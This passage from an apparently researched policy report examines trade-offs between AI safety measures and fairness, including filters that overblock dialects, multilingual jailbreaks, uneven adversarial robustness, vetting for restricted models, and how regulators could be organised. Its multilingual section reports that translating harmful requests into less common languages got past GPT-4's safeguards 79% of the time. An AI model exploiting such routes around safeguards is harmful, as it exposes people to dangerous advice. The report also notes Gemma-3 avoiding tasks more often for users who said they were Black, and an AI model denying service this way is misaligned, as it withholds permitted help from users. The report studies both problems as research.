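Unfamiliar spelling does not explain the dialect results. Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to standard English until its measured difference in meaning from the original matched that of the dialect versions. The errors hardly changed how often NSFW-T blocked harmless requests. However, NSFW-T blocked Indian English about as often as standard English, and Jamaican English less often. A language model wrote the dialect versions, so real speakers might get different results.

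The Llama Guard figures are harder to interpret because they come only from sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, and because the sentences about transgender people may have differed in other ways. Two students reviewed a sample that included many disputed cases and would have kept 91.3% of the sentences flagged by Llama Guard or two similar tools.

Wang and Song's result is more convincing because they held the wording constant. All four models scored above 95% for overall accuracy, which hid the gap for women. When Hy4 Preview missed a statement about women, it often described the statement as "personal dislike", but it classified the same words about another group as an attack on that group. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. It also led one model to stop protecting immigrants, whom the definition left out.

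In the same study, most of the differences between groups in wrongly flagged statements disappeared once the wording was the same for every group. Those differences had come from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group now use among themselves), which the benchmark included for only some groups. People who use reclaimed slurs still have a problem, since Llama Guard 3 often flagged two of these words as hateful in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

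Refusals can be uneven too. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The model avoided the task about 29% of the time when the user said he was Black, 5% when the request was in African American English and did not mention race, and 4% when it was in standard English with no personal details. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets past safeguards that react to words such as "Black", but their figures suggest more simply that the user's description of himself raised the rate. Almost all the evasions were replies such as a request for the full prompt, and another model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The user still got worse service for saying he was Black, but the study is weak evidence that a safety measure was responsible.

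### Weaker protection in less common languages

In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into less common languages, but less than 15% of the time with widely used ones, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). A person asking in Zulu, or an attacker using a translation program, could therefore receive dangerous advice that the model would have refused to give in English.

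More recent models can be harder to misuse outside English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models with elaborate English and Korean prompts designed to trick them into helping with weapons, terrorism and crime. The models gave less harmful answers in Korean. With plain requests, Korean's advantage shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones, so part of it probably arose because the tricks worked less well in translation. Korean is far more common online than Zulu, so the result may not hold for the languages with the weakest protection.

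*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the success rate of translated attacks varied widely across eight open models. In ten of the languages, from Albanian to Dutch, the rate was always below 1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss but ranged from 7.9% to 20.6% for Apertus-70B, so the choice of model mattered more than the language.

A low rate of harmful responses does not always mean that a model is safe. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found low rates in several less common languages where models also seldom refused, often because they had not understood the request. Such a model is safe only because it is useless in that language, and it may become dangerous once the developer improves its grasp of the language.

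Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that overblocking and weak protection have the same cause: filters react to words instead of to what a message does. (Two of the three work for an online-safety company.) They tested five open systems in 11 languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

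Sabadin and colleagues also warn against reporting only wrongly blocked messages. A filter that understood no Amharic and let every Amharic message through would never block a harmless one. Amharic speakers would then appear to be the best-treated group, even though the filter gave them no protection.

### Robustness against fairness

Attackers can also fool a model by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. To prevent this, developers use adversarial training, in which they alter images themselves and train the model to classify them correctly. This makes the model more robust, meaning harder to fool, but the benefit can be uneven. In 2021, Han Xu and colleagues reported that a model trained this way recognised 67% of altered pictures of cars but only 17% of altered pictures of cats. On ordinary pictures, the figures were 93% and 65%.

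A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose a program gives each picture a single score and calls it a car if the score is above a cut-off. Cars look much alike, so their scores follow a bell curve around 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Cats vary more, so theirs centre on −3 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can move any score 1.5 points in the wrong direction. With equal numbers of cats and cars, the cut-offs that minimise total errors give these results:

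| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary cars misclassified | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary cats misclassified | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Average error on altered pictures | 18.1% | 14.6% |

Cars' scores are close together, so moving a score by 1.5 points is a big change for a car but a modest one for a cat. The best defence is therefore to move the cut-off away from the cars and towards the cats. This reduces overall errors under attack but doubles the errors on cats when there is no attack.

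The same thing could happen to people if a group's faces, voices or writing varied more in the features a model uses. An attacker can also fool some models more easily about one group than another. Vedant Nanda and colleagues found this difference between demographic groups in some image classifiers in 2021.

Xu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by tracking each class during training and giving more weight or a wider safety margin to those that performed worse. In 2023 Zeming Wei and colleagues adjusted the training settings separately for each class and improved both overall robustness and the results for the weakest class, so part of the unfairness had come from treating every class identically in training. Applying this to groups of people is harder because the developer would need to know which group each training example belonged to, and privacy law may restrict that information.

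### Who gets access to restricted models?

A developer can also reduce misuse by vetting the organisations that may use a model, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. Vetting makes it less likely that someone will use the model to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, but it has error rates too.

The developer can't observe an applicant's intentions, so it has to rely on signs such as a known employer, a biosafety committee or a security team. These signs also reflect wealth. Suppose 8,000 honest researchers from large institutions and 2,000 from small ones apply, and the developer requires a letter from a biosafety committee. If 95% of the first group and 40% of the second can provide one, the rule turns away 400 researchers from large institutions and 1,200 from small ones. Researchers from small institutions would then make up three-quarters of the honest applicants rejected, though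 they are only a fifth of all honest applicants.

Some of these rejections would also reduce safety. A laboratory in a poor country may be the first to see a new disease, and a small hospital with old software may have the most to gain from a model that finds security flaws. Both could still use the public version for most work, but its filters might block the specialised questions they most need to ask. Few companies publish figures on who receives special access, so outsiders can seldom tell how often such organisations are turned away.

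Developers could accept a recommendation from a regional health agency or a larger university that knows the applicant. They could also let a researcher submit one approved task to a supervised system, which would require less trust than open-ended access. Publishing approval rates by country and type of institution would show whether these options worked. But a developer would still have reason to refuse an applicant nobody could vouch for, because a mistaken approval could cause far more harm than a mistaken refusal.

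### Measures that help with both

Better training data can make a filter both safer and fairer. Kim and colleagues retrained the type of filter used in NSFW-T. When trained only on standard English, it was 95% accurate on average but 68% accurate for the worst-served group. With equal amounts of standard English and the five dialects, both figures rose to almost 100%. Even when dialect made up 1% of the data, or about 40 examples, the average gap in wrongly blocked requests shrank from 11.5 percentage points to about 0.1. The same language model generated the training and test examples, so real dialect would probably be harder to learn.

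Safety can also improve for everyone while the relative gap between groups grows. In the results for open models, attacks on Apertus-8B succeeded between 7.5% and 15% of the time across the ten languages, compared with 1.3% to 6.7% for the newer Apertus 1.5-8B. The rate fell least in Amharic, from 7.8% to 6.7%, while in Chinese it fell from 15% to 1.3%. Attacks in Amharic now succeed about five times as often as attacks in Chinese. A developer that reported only the average would miss this gap.

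Monitoring after release can find such gaps. Each month, a developer could have native speakers review 1,000 allowed and 1,000 blocked requests in every major language. If they found 80 harmful requests among the allowed ones in Tagalog and only 10 in English, the developer would have found both a security weakness and an inequality. Reviewing the blocked requests would keep the developer from fixing the weakness by blocking Tagalog speakers indiscriminately. The reviewers would need to see some private messages, so the developer should remove names and keep the samples small.

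Uncertainty estimates can also help if the developer sends doubtful cases to a person. The NSFW-T filter gave one harmless description of a bedroom a risk score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. A reviewer could correct that mistake if the company sent them every request scored between 0.3 and 0.8. But the filter scored another harmless request, for a picture of a boy on a skateboard, at 0.92 in African American English and would have blocked it without review. In 2021 Erik Jones and colleagues found that letting a model abstain when unsure can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. Developers need to check whether a model's confidence is equally reliable for each group.

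### Technical conflicts and design faults

A conflict between safety and fairness is technical if no available design can improve one without harming the other. The program that sorts cats from cars has such a conflict if it uses one score and one cut-off, because any cut-off that reduces errors on cats increases errors on cars. A filter's cut-off creates a similar conflict for speakers of a dialect, because raising it blocks fewer of their harmless messages but lets through more of the harmful ones.

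If a different design could improve both safety and fairness, the conflict between them comes from the measure's design. Retraining NSFW-T on more dialects improved both, so its unfairness was not necessary for safety. Developers can also choose what evidence to accept when vetting users, since a letter from a wealthy institution is only one way to establish trust. Similarly, a model can refuse a request for a weapon without being prejudiced against people who speak African American English. This hidden prejudice remains mostly because developers have focused on open racism when training and testing models.

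The distinction can change over time. The trade-off between cats and cars would disappear if the program gained a second measurement that clearly separated them. So when a company says that treating a group better would weaken security, a regulator should ask whether the company has tried better data or a new design, or has only moved the cut-off.

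## Should one authority handle both, and do the two agendas compete for attention?

A regulator needs to understand both attacks and discrimination to judge whether a company could have made a filter secure and fair. Few people are expert in both, because the subjects belong to separate research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. These communities disagree about which harms deserve priority, and a single authority responsible for both subjects might neglect one of them.

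### What the communities say about each other

The AI safety community grew out of the work of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a system smarter than people might escape human control. Its researchers study how to test, monitor and restrain capable models. The AI ethics community draws more on social science and applied ethics. It studies harms such as biased decisions from systems already in use, and who should be held accountable for them.

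Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the main criticism of each field. Critics of AI safety say that speculation about catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics say that engineers cannot build calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" into a model.

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms became prominent in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), one version of this argument assumes that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype then draws effort away from present harms. The paper doubts both assumptions, and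 suggests that ChatGPT's success caused the investment, which then caused the worry. But it accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

The charge of vagueness is fair for some of the field's demands but not all. An engineer can do little with "treat applicants justly" but can easily test "keep the gap in selection rates below five percentage points." Safety rules can be vague too, and Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

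The two agendas may also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does today can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For instance, a government might struggle to manage a pandemic if biased systems had destroyed people's trust in public bodies.

### How separate are the communities?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors in the same way and examined who co-wrote papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

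They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. These three percentages fit together only if the calculation leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author. To see this, suppose there is one collaboration between the communities for every S within safety and E within ethics:

S ÷ (S + 1) = 0.735, so S ≈ 2.77

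E ÷ (E + 1) = 0.682, so E ≈ 2.14

(S + E) ÷ (S + E + 1) ≈ 0.831

The headline figure covers only the pure authors and leaves out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. The divide is still real, since random pairing among the pure authors would put only about half of collaborations within one community.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that only a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the split between the two fields. Co-authorship also misses people who use each other's work without writing together.

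Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers study rather than whom they work with. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One author read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three types of risk and three types of remedy.

Both sets of papers dealt with unexplained systems, unreliable benchmarks, poor information about training data and weak governance, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never did. Only the safety papers studied how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

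The wording of safety and ethics papers has become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar. Their results also depend on one person's reading of abstracts and on their choice of laboratories. Even so, the overlap in testing and benchmarks suggests a public authority could use some of the same technical staff for both subjects, though it would have to recruit from both communities.

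### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about bias?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether such narratives distract the public. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

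The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the many hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such drop.

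This is good evidence that one alarming article doesn't make people forget about bias, but weaker evidence about years of alarming coverage, because participants read the headlines only once. Campaigners may not need to talk about extinction to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern than extinction did. Some of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in which messages succeed.

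### Why public concern is different from a budget

A survey participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a finance ministry cannot spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which do not settle how institutions set their agendas and divide funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

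Suppose an AI agency has 20 people working on bias and 20 on catastrophic risk. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the government pays for 20 more safety staff. The share working on bias falls from a half to a third, but the agency can investigate as many biased systems as before. If the government instead moves 10 people from bias to safety, the agency can investigate only half as many. The public might be equally worried about bias in both cases, so a researcher would need to compare staff numbers, investigations and hours of legislative debate from before and after the attack to tell the two cases apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding an open question.

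Recent legislation is weak evidence that the agendas compete. The EU's delay was largely due to late standards, and Colorado's repeal was largely due to costs and federal pressure.

### How Britain and the United States narrowed their institutes' work

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

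Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the institute gave up little work on bias, but it also lost a reason to do more. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination. This answers the accusation that the government had abandoned the subject, but such a programme does not replace testing for bias in the unreleased models that developers share with the institute.

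Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" that a government agency had dropped its focus on bias in AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to closer ties with defence because weaknesses in frontier models could themselves threaten national security.

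The government mentioned bias together with freedom of speech, so it may have made the change to keep the institute out of political arguments about what AI systems should say, rather than because safety work needed the money. Either way, the case shows how easily a minister can remove one of two missions from an institute whose remit is not fixed in law.

British policy still centres on security. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on cyber defence, loss of control and incidents involving AI agents. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Future legislation could also cover fairness, since Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling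 to agree on which risks its rules should address.

The United States made a similar change in June 2025. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

### The EU's divided supervision

The EU has given its AI Office more power without closing or absorbing the bodies that protect rights. The new powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

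Suppose the developer of a large model builds a hiring tool on it and sells the tool to the supermarket. Once the hiring rules apply in December 2027, four kinds of authority could be involved:

- The AI Office would supervise the developer, for both the model and the tool.
- A national market surveillance authority would supervise the supermarket's use of the tool.
- An equality body could examine whether the tool discriminated.
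- A data protection authority could examine how the companies handled applicants' data.

Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can demand access to a developer's system, inspect its offices, copy records and question staff. It can also impose a penalty for each day the developer refuses to cooperate. But national authorities still supervise some of the systems that developers build on their own models, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and many of those used by police forces and banks.

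If a national authority suspects that the developer has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The law entitles the Office to adequate resources, but the EU's normal budget process sets the amount. A busy office could therefore concentrate on dangerous models and postpone work on hiring tools, even though it is responsible for both.

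Equality bodies have a partial safeguard against this. They can request any documents kept under the AI Act that they need for their work, and the market surveillance authority must obtain these from the company if necessary. They also keep their own powers to question companies directly. However, information that the AI Office gathers with its investigative powers "shall be used only for the purpose of" the AI Act, so a developer might argue that an equality body cannot use the Office's inspection findings in a discrimination case.

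### The case for a single authority

A single authority would make better use of scarce technical staff. Suppose four regulators each need a team of model testers in 30% of months, at unrelated times. If each hires its own, there will be four teams, idle most of the time. Two shared teams would be too few only when three or four regulators needed one in the same month, and the probability of that is

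4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08

Two teams would therefore be enough in about 92% of months. The saving is smaller in practice, because one serious incident can create work for every regulator at once, and a biologist cannot replace a statistician who studies hiring.

A single authority would also see evidence that separate bodies might miss. If a developer tightened its biology filter and the filter then blocked more harmless questions in Portuguese, the same officials could weigh the security gain against the unfairness to Portuguese speakers. Separate regulators might give the developer contradictory orders. South Korea has one ministry for both subjects, but its light penalties make it a poor test of whether a single authority works.

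### The danger that one mission displaces the other

Financial regulation shows that an authority with two missions can neglect either one, including the one that prevents disasters. Before 2010, American banking regulators were responsible both for keeping banks solvent and for protecting many of their customers. Critics said that customers came second, and Congress created a separate consumer agency. Britain's Financial Services Authority also had both jobs, but before the 2008 crisis it paid too little attention to whether banks could survive. Parliament later split the authority's work between two regulators.

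In AI, fairness is probably more at risk of neglect than safety, because an escaped agent needs a response that day and a biased hiring tool rarely does. An authority that handles weapons research also has good reasons for secrecy, and officials used to withholding test results may also withhold error rates that could safely be public. Equality bodies, by contrast, often advise people who complain, and those people need to trust that the body supports equal treatment.

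Separate budgets and legal duties would reduce these dangers inside one authority. But the head of the authority would still decide which problems got the best staff.

### One technical centre for several regulators

A government could instead keep its regulators separate and give them a shared technical centre. The centre would employ testers, run secure computers and maintain software, while each regulator would decide what to test and what the results meant in law. An equality regulator could ask the centre to send a model thousands of paired CVs, then judge whether any difference in how the model treated them was unlawful. A safety regulator could ask the centre to test whether the same model would help with cyberattacks.

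| | Single authority | Separate authorities | Separate authorities with a shared centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Its own staff | Each authority's staff | The centre |
| Who decides what the results mean in law | The single authority | The authority responsible for that law | The authority responsible for that law |
| Main advantage | All the evidence and powers are in one place | Each mission has its own leadership | Small regulators get expert help |
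| Main danger | Urgent safety work displaces fairness | Some authorities lack technical staff | The centre neglects some regulators' requests |

A shared centre is the best of these designs for most countries, because a regulator such as New York City's consumer department will probably never employ enough AI specialists. The centre still needs rules to stop safety work from displacing fairness work, since its director could treat every weapons test as urgent and every bias test as routine. A law could reserve a minimum share of the centre's time for each regulator and require the centre to publish how many requests it received, completed and refused. Regulators could lend one another unused time, and the government could briefly suspend the minimum in an emergency.

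The EU has part of this arrangement. National authorities can call on a scientific panel of independent experts that also advises the AI Office, though they may have to pay for its help. A small authority might hesitate to spend its budget on a test that may find nothing, so central funding would work better.

Britain's institute could become such a centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, so bias tests for other regulators would need extra people. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Britain, could specify the tests and interpret the results, so the institute would not have to become an expert on that law.

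The larger obstacle is that the institute cannot legally compel developers to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute took 17 days to regain access. Developers have less reason to volunteer for bias tests, whose results could help someone sue them, than for security tests, which can reveal flaws before attackers find them. Parliament would therefore have to give the centre a right of access that covered both kinds of test.
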